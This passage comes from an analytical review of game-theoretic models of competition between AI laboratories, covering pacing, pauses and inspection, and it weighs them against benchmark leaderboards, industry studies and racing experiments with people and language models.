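With constant hazard, racing for ever is an equilibrium if the detection rate is below

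ρα/(λ − α + β)

where ρ is the discount rate. In the paper's illustration, ρ = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, which gives 1/15. Perpetual racing is then self-enforcing if it takes more than 15 periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average lag.

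Doubt about the rival's rationality makes coordination harder. Suppose each laboratory thinks that the other may be a type that never stops. With the same parameters and an average detection lag of 2 periods, there are three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Nobody ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational laboratories may stop at once or race for ever |
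| Above 17.4% | Two rational laboratories may still race for ever, but only with limited probability |

In the last zone, the probability that two rational laboratories race forever falls quickly as each becomes more confident that the other is rational. If each thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of being rational, that probability is at most 4.4 percent.

These low trust levels come from an extreme example in which racing brings disaster within one period 63 percent of the time. If λ is 0.6 instead of 1, nobody stops unless the chance that the rival is rational is at least 38 percent. The paper's parameters also violate its condition that the discount rate exceed α − β. The payoffs behind these figures are still finite, but the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

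As detection gets faster, cooperation can break down before it becomes possible again. With the chance that the rival is rational fixed at 8.3 percent, both laboratories can agree to stop on the same date if detection takes 3.3 periods on average. If it takes 1 period, neither will, because each loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Once it takes about half a period, a laboratory can stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow soon.

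When trust is this low, though, better monitoring alone does little. At half a period, the theorem still allows two rational laboratories to race for ever up to 90 percent of the time, and even instant detection lowers that limit only to 30 percent.

### Is a close race more dangerous?

A large gap was a problem for pacing because the leader would not wait for the follower. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that a small gap is dangerous too, because rivals who know they are close choose less safety. In their model, two states compete once to build a military technology. Each starts with a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which reduces its performance by the same amount. The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows.

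The risk of disaster also depends on enmity, which is how much a state loses if its rival succeeds, and decisiveness, which is how reliably the better performer wins. When the better performer always wins and both states know the capability gap, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 90 percent at a gap of 0.09 and 50 percent at a gap of 0.45. At a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

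So revealing capabilities makes a race safer when the rivals are far apart and more dangerous when they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's safety choices matter too, because each side relies partly on the other's caution.

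Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. American officials, who could not check the claims, believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union 4. The case fits the model, but a few chosen cases cannot establish which effect usually dominates.

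Their result is consistent with the case for transparency in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because the players use information differently in the two models. In the one-time race, a state learns how close its rival is but cannot respond later to the rival's choice. In the continuing race, a laboratory learns that its rival has sped up and can respond. An inspection scheme that publishes capability scores without revealing changes in speed may therefore bring the danger of transparency without its benefit.

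Enmity can also reverse the effect of the gap. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of earlier work by Stafford and co-authors, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In the related working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a moderately hostile follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. No single gap is safest in all of these models.

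### Sharing technology, or slowing down alone

Eliminating the gap could remove the reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each devote a fixed share of their computing power to research. Each laboratory's research adds to a danger they all share. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but bears only part of the added danger.

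If every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so each would face all the danger it created. Gan finds that they would then slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Instant copying also stalled progress in the earlier races, because it removed the reward for innovating, but here the slowdown makes everyone safer.

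The result holds only if sharing is complete and immediate. As Gan acknowledges, real releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals. A partial release might help a follower catch up while still leaving a lead worth competing for.

Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway. In the calibrated example, the three take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

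Gan takes the 75 percent as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model doesn't provide evidence for it. The comparison between one laboratory's restraint and a common rule is more useful, but it depends on the assumption that laboratories choose their research shares only once. This means no laboratory can make its restraint conditional on its rivals' later behaviour. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that ability to respond makes pacing possible without a binding rule.

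### How long can a pause last?

A pause can become harder to keep even if the capability gap doesn't change. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies an agreement between a leading country and a follower. If the follower breaks it in secret, its own research closes the gap at speed a, while copying removes a share μ of the remaining gap each month. It therefore catches up after

(1/μ)·ln(1 + μg/a)

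months, where g is the gap when the pause begins. Copying slows down as the gap closes, so catching up with a halted leader takes longer than the follower's usual lag. If the follower is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from copying, it needs about 12 months.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a later breakout takes less time. In Gan's full calibration, a breakout by the follower would take 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who take ten months to detect a breakout would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

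The paper also calculates how much inspection the two countries will accept. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. To remove the temptation to break out, inspectors must catch a breakout in time with probability 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. As the time available to catch a breakout shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive, and after 18.9 months they cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of inspection extends this limit to 31.8 months.

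As Gan says, no evidence determines those payoffs, so the exact dates should be given little weight. If the chance of detection is 32 percent, a country that breaks out has a 68 percent chance of success, which governments might find intolerable. In the calibration, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still reaches the final milestone second, because the leader moves faster once it restarts, so breaking out benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

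The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. Whatever its dates, a five-year pause would need a limit on the growth of computing power, or inspections that get faster or cheaper as chips accumulate.

### The proposals of 2026

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit the middle region of the hazard model, in which a laboratory would pace if others did, but not alone.

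Amodei's September call for pacing resembles *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* more than *Racing to Ruin*, because it doesn't require anyone to stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Such public support may change what laboratories expect of one another, which matters when racing and pacing are both equilibria, but it doesn't let any laboratory see what its rivals are training.

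The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but even if every laboratory gave 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. In the model with hidden progress, audits would also help if they showed rivals that a laboratory had sped up. Private audits that check only safety procedures would leave the lag unchanged.

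*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety work advances at a fixed speed, which fits these proposals poorly. Real laboratories choose how much to spend on safety work and may need more capable systems to do it well. A pause that also slowed safety research would be worth less than the model implies.

The laboratories in the model also agree about the hazard, but real ones may not. Suppose one believes it is 0.15 a year and the other 0.05. With the earlier numbers, both value joint pacing at 5 years of profit, but the first values joint racing at 4 and the second values it at 6.7. The second would break away even if it knew its rival would see it at once and race in response. Inspectors could report that it had sped up, but only better evidence about the danger would give it a reason to slow down.

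## Do the models fit what firms, laboratories and test subjects do?

The models disagree about who tries harder and about whether a lead grows. Some evidence on both questions comes from benchmark scores of AI systems, studies of older industries, and experiments in which people or language models race for points. Nobody collected this evidence to test a gap game between two AI laboratories, so each piece bears on only part of the theory.

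### How often does the lead change hands?

The research organisation Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 topped its Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, 17 later models had held first place, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times.

That count is too high for a gap game, because a laboratory that replaces its own model still has the lead. The next table counts laboratories instead of models, using the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

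| Laboratory in the lead | From | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | at least 65 |

The leading laboratory changed nine times. In eight other cases, a new OpenAI model replaced an earlier OpenAI model as the leader. Between February 2024 and mid-August 2026, OpenAI led about three quarters of the time, and the first four times it lost the lead, it regained it within twelve weeks.

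This is hard to reconcile with strong tipping, under which OpenAI's long lead with GPT-4 should have grown. It looks more like Hörner's perpetual race, where a firm that falls behind fights to regain the lead. But the same pattern would appear if one laboratory had more resources than its rivals and release dates depended partly on luck, even if that laboratory never reacted to anyone.

Some of the nine changes may not have happened at all. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90 percent interval around each score is more than 6 points wide. Epoch AI ranks models by their central estimates and acknowledges that several leads would have lasted longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also recalculates old scores as new benchmarks arrive. In the edition that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points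 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the September edition, Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead, so the ninth change of leader appears in only one of the two editions.

### A small gap and a moving frontier

The size of the gap is more informative than the name of the leader. Here are the best scores of OpenAI and Anthropic at matching dates in 2026, again from the September edition:

| Date | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's lead |
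|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 155.1 | 150.0 | 5.1 |
| 1 March | 156.2 | 155.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 April | 158.6 | 155.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 May | 161.7 | 155.9 | 5.8 |
| 1 June | 161.7 | 157.7 | 4.0 |
| 1 July | 161.7 | 162.5 | −0.8 |

Over these six months OpenAI's best score rose by 6.6 points and Anthropic's by 12.5. The gap changes abruptly whenever one of them releases a model, so comparing only March and May would suggest that the lead was growing, while comparing only May and July would suggest that it was shrinking.

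Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the trend line for models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the widest gap in the table amounts to five months of progress and the narrowest to three weeks.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024 and puts it at 90 percent. On either estimate, the frontier sped up once and then held its new pace. That fits a new technique that made everybody's training more productive better than it fits a self-reinforcing race, in which progress should keep accelerating. But this comparison depends on the index's scale, and nobody has shown that a point on the index always represents the same ratio of task lengths, as a gap game requires.

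Choosing OpenAI and Anthropic also makes the race look closer than it is, because they are the two that ended up in front. xAI's Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind the best model in July 2025, but a year later Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points behind. Google led in early December 2025 and was 7.9 points behind on 1 July 2026. Gaps between particular laboratories can therefore widen quickly. With several laboratories in the race, the best two can be close at every date even if no pair tends to stay close.

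Other gaps have persisted. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag varying between four and 14 months. It also reports that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026. The lag between Chinese and American models has neither closed nor kept growing over three years, as the linear race predicts when the leader trains just enough more than the follower to offset copying.

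Equal scores don't guarantee equal earnings either. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 joint first on its general and coding indexes. On the general index, Astra cost about 40 percent as much per task as Fable. The two are level in a game whose only state is capability, but a customer would see Astra as the clear leader because it costs so much less.

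### Do followers catch up?

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model competition between developers and then look for the pattern the model predicts in data. In the model, each developer spreads its investment over categories such as coding and mathematics to maximize its head-to-head wins against rivals, minus the cost of investment.

The developers make this choice every period, but consider only the current period each time. In the two-period example at the start, a laboratory that did this would have valued first-period training at 2 instead of 11.9. These developers never invest to make a rival give up, and no follower drops out because of the investment it still has to make. The model can therefore show catching up, but it leaves out the strategic reactions that caused tipping in the earlier games.

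With two developers and one category, the condition for catch-up is that the follower's capability rises in every period by at least a fixed share φ of the gap. Raman and colleagues prove that all gaps then shrink to zero, provided that the returns to further investment eventually fall to almost nothing.

That proviso matters a lot, because it brings the leader almost to a halt as well. Suppose instead that the leader keeps gaining 3 points per period and the follower gains half the gap. The gap then settles at 6 points, where the follower also gains 3 points per period. As long as the leader keeps advancing at the same speed, this kind of catch-up leads to a steady gap rather than parity.

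Raman and colleagues also work out when self-interest is enough to produce catch-up. Their main requirement is that a developer that is further behind gets more progress from a unit of investment. More precisely, the square of that progress must be at least h times the gap, for some positive h. The guaranteed share is then

φ = p·h/(M + p·h)

where p is the least that a bit of extra capability can add to the developer's win rate, and M is the fastest that the marginal cost of investment can rise. With p = 0.1, h = 2 and M = 0.2, the follower closes at least half of the gap per period, before counting what the leader adds. If M is 0.6, as it might be when chips are scarce, the guarantee falls to a quarter. Raman and colleagues concede that the requirement is restrictive when a large gap coexists with small returns to further investment. That is exactly the situation of a laboratory that has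 run out of data or good ideas.

The evidence comes from LM Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

The main result is that a developer's release brings larger improvements in the categories where the developer's gap was larger just before the release. A gap 10 points larger is associated with an improvement 4.8 points larger, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The relationship is positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. It still holds after a check for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad score to be followed by a better one.

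It is less clear whether developers are catching up to the leader or only returning to their usual distance behind it. The regression gives every developer its own baseline in every category, so the 4.8 points describe what happens when a developer is further behind than it usually is. A company that always trails, usually by 100 points, and quickly returns to that gap whenever it slips to 120 would show strong catch-up. The result is good evidence against leads that grow without limit, but it is compatible with some developers always remaining behind.

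Raman and colleagues also report more direct evidence on convergence. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked one shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the 50th by 66 percent. Part of this could come from growth in the number of models, which fills the ranks near the top even if no developer catches up. They therefore also count developers, and find 2.4 times as many within 100 points of the leader as before, though new entrants can raise that number too.

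Another reason for caution is that LM Arena visitors who ask everyday questions, like the households in *The Power Game*, eventually gain almost nothing from further improvement. Once both answers are good, these visitors choose between them almost at random, so the ratings converge even if the gap in the systems' ability to do a week of programming does not narrow.

The same data do count against the draft's assumption that the leader gets all the repeat business. Raman and colleagues match the ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the leader account for 70 percent of the matched traffic. A model 150 points behind loses 70 percent of comparisons with the leader, yet such models still have many users. Traffic has also become less concentrated, with an index of how many developers effectively share it rising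 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

So the kink at parity is probably much less sharp than in the draft, and a follower has more to gain from staying in the race. The evidence is limited because OpenRouter carries a small and unusual part of the market, and some of its traffic comes from software that picks the model automatically. Traffic also doesn't measure profit, since a cheap model can process a lot of text for very little money.

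Developers also differ in what they are good at. After adjusting for overall strength and the difficulty of each category, Raman and colleagues find that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stay above or below expectation in every quarter. Relative to their overall ratings, Anthropic is persistently weaker in the English category and Cohere is persistently stronger in creative writing. This supports the objection that a single gap leaves out too much, although the differences have been shrinking recently.

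### Intel, AMD and disk drives

Older industries have decades of data on prices and sales, which AI lacks. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, fitted a dynamic game to the market for personal-computer processors. In the model, firms choose prices and research spending, and customers decide whether to replace their computer or wait for a better one. They then used the fitted model to simulate the industry without AMD, Intel's smaller rival.

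Processor quality improved 4.2 percent faster in the simulation, but buyers were worse off by about 12 billion dollars a year because Intel charged more. Technology can apparently keep advancing after a race has ended, which counts against the prediction that leaders reduce their effort once the follower is far behind.

This happens because a processor lasts for years, so a monopolist competes with the chips it has already sold and has to improve on them to sell more. But customers pay for AI by the month or by the amount of text, so a leading laboratory can collect that money without giving anyone a reason to upgrade. The result would carry over to AI only to the extent that better systems bring in new uses, as they do for the producers in *The Power Game*.

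Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied the disk-drive industry, where firms competed for years on how much data a drive could hold. Between 1971 and 1988, firms behind the technological leader were more likely to innovate than the leader. This supports Doraszelski's model, in which the follower works harder to make up for lost ground, and counts against the discouragement effect. It fits less well with models in which the leader has the most to lose.

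Neither study provides much evidence about tipping between AI laboratories. Goettler and Gordon's answer comes from a simulation without AMD, so it is only as reliable as the model they fitted. Lerner's comparison is closer to the raw data, but it measures success at improving disk drives, and a follower may improve more often just because it can copy what the leader has already shown to work.

### Races for money in the laboratory

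An experimenter can set players' returns, costs and information, then test whether they invest as they would in equilibrium. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, had subjects play a multi-stage patent race based on Harris and Vickers's model. The results only partly supported the theory.

The race in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) is closer to a gap game, because it has no fixed end and offers prizes along the way. In theory, small changes in the parameters determine whether two players keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader. The subjects responded far less to such changes than the theory predicts. In most treatments one player ended up well ahead, and investment was highest when the two were close.

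That finding is a reason to trust the direction of the effects in earlier sections more than the thresholds at which they become dominant. In the linear-quadratic race, a lead shrank when the curvature m was 0.0030 and grew when it was 0.0033. If people playing for money do not respond to differences that small, laboratories that can only guess at their own returns are unlikely to do so.

In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) tested the step-by-step theory. They made competition tougher by cutting the income two players received while they were level. As the theory predicts, level players invested more and followers invested less, particularly when the game was going to end soon. Pairs also spent less time level. This is the clearest support for any of the theory's predictions, and it concerns the mechanism by which tough price competition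 can stall a race.

### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

In these experiments, effort is costly but safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead uses the race already described, in which speed is dangerous. Players choose between Safe development and faster, Unsafe development. Whoever has gone further at the end wins 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split it.

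Playing Unsafe also earns more immediately. If the rival plays Safe, Unsafe earns 2.4 units in that round and Safe earns 1. If the rival plays Unsafe, the figures are 2 and 0.6. At the end, a player who has won or tied may lose everything. The probability of this loss is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 of them finished.

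Before collecting data, they predicted that people would play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60. The difference turned out to be 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The 10 percent treatment, which they added later, led to more Unsafe play by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper has this the other way round, but the regressions and the discussion agree with each other.)

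It would be easy to conclude that people in a race ignore danger. The payoffs suggest a duller explanation. The next table works out what a player can expect from a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe:

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, and it exposes the player to only a ninth of the maximum risk. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent lowers the value of that plan from 103 to 99. Real rivals fight back, which complicates the calculation, but the treatment barely reduced the value of the least risky way to get ahead.

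The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which Fernández Domingos and Han did after their planned tests found nothing. They predict each choice from the previous round's choices and from the distance between the players. The effect of position depends on what both players did in the previous round. These are the odds implied by their fullest regression:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
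|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

Being ahead went with more cautious play if both players had just played Safe, but with more Unsafe play if the leader had just played Unsafe. The first result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out each player's first choice. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is too strong a title for these results.

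The rules also give a follower a reason other than fear to play Unsafe. Only players who win or tie can suffer the setback, so a player who is sure to lose can play Unsafe in every remaining round and earn more in each without risking anything. A real laboratory in second place has no such protection if it causes an accident.

A rival's behaviour had a larger effect than position. In a simpler version of the regression, the odds of playing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival had played it. This supports models in which laboratories react to each other over models in which they follow committed plans. But some pairs may have played Unsafe often throughout, which would look like reaction. The planned analysis allows for differences between pairs. When the two regressions include comparable terms, the odds rise by a factor of 1.9 in the simpler one but only 1.3 in the planned one,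 and the lower estimate just misses the usual standard of significance.

Small stakes limit all of these experiments. A player who can lose only a few minutes and a modest prize can act out of curiosity or spite in a way that a company with investors and a payroll cannot. Fernández Domingos and Han gave people two minutes for each decision. A setback in their game also hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game cannot test the models in which one laboratory's speed endangers both.

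### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* gives the same game to AI systems. The study compares 60 player histories from each of seven OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

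A model can come close to the human average without playing like a person. The rival's last choice was the best predictor of what people did next. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the distance between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. When the researchers grouped similar histories, they found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while nearly every history from the two Claude models fell into two of them.

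In races with three to five players, changing the wording of the prompt could reverse the effect of falling behind. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 33 percent of rounds when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. After the researchers described the head of its company as someone who likes large risks, it played Unsafe in 50 percent of rounds when it was last and 63 percent when it was leading. The payoffs had not changed, so no equilibrium can explain the reversal.

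The study also checks whether a model can follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. A player that loses track of the gap cannot apply a rule that depends on it. The check did not include the seven models in the main comparison, which may well do better.

These results are weaker evidence of how companies behave than the experiments with people, because a language model has nothing to gain from the prize and may have been trained on the literature on AI races. They would matter more if laboratories let language models make their investment decisions.

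### One flat gap, three explanations

If OpenAI and Anthropic stay within a few benchmark points of each other for another year, strong imitation could explain it, but so could evenly matched investment or benchmarks that no longer measure the difference.

The first two are hard to separate because the rule for the gap contains both. Suppose the gap stays at 0.29 and the leader invests 0.4 per period. The follower must be investing 96 percent as much as the leader if copying removes 5 percent of the gap per period, but only 64 percent as much if copying removes half of it. A chart of capability looks the same in both cases. But if the leader stopped all copying, the gap would grow by 0.0145 per period in the first case and by 0.145 in the second.

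The seven-month Chinese lag has the same ambiguity, since a lag in time doesn't by itself reveal the imitation rate.

Benchmarks can hide a gap altogether. The table applies the success formula from *The Power Game* to a task of 100 steps, as a follower and a leader both improve:

| Follower's capability | Leader's capability | True gap | Follower's score | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 16% | 51% |
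| 7 | 8 | 1 | 91% | 97% |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 97% | 99.5% |

From the first row to the last, the true gap doubles while the gap in scores falls from 35 points to about 3. Epoch AI reduces this problem by combining easy and hard benchmarks, but the problem remains if even the hardest ones are nearly solved.

The scores also leave out systems that nobody outside the laboratory can test. Epoch AI notes in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for reasons of safety, business or competition. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Epoch AI recounts that selected partners used it to find software bugs before its public release. Epoch AI's data list an early version of that model without a score. OpenAI's 5.8-point lead on the index on 1 May was therefore a lead only among the models that could be scored.

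Investment is harder still to observe. Laboratories do not regularly publish how they divide their computing power between training new models and serving customers. Spending on data centres does not reveal this split, because the same chips can do either job, so a company that doubles its capacity may be racing harder or just serving more customers.

To distinguish the three explanations, researchers would need to measure how fast a gap closes when both laboratories put the same effective effort into training. This requires monthly figures for the computing power each laboratory devotes to training and research, along with its best internal model's scores on tasks that the model still often fails. It also requires an estimate of how much progress each laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power, since better algorithms can make up for fewer chips.

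If the gap shrinks quickly at equal effort, copying is strong. If it hardly moves and the two laboratories have been investing about the same amount, balanced investment keeps them level. If the gap on the hard tasks is growing while the public index stays flat, the apparent parity is an artefact of the benchmarks. Independent evaluators working inside both laboratories could collect these numbers without publishing them.

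Until then, the best available substitute is to watch what happens when access to the leader's system changes, since distillation depends on that access. If followers tend to lose ground while a leader keeps its best system private, and to recover it soon after a release, copying must account for much of their progress. One episode such as Mythos Preview is not enough to tell, because the followers were also training new models in those months.
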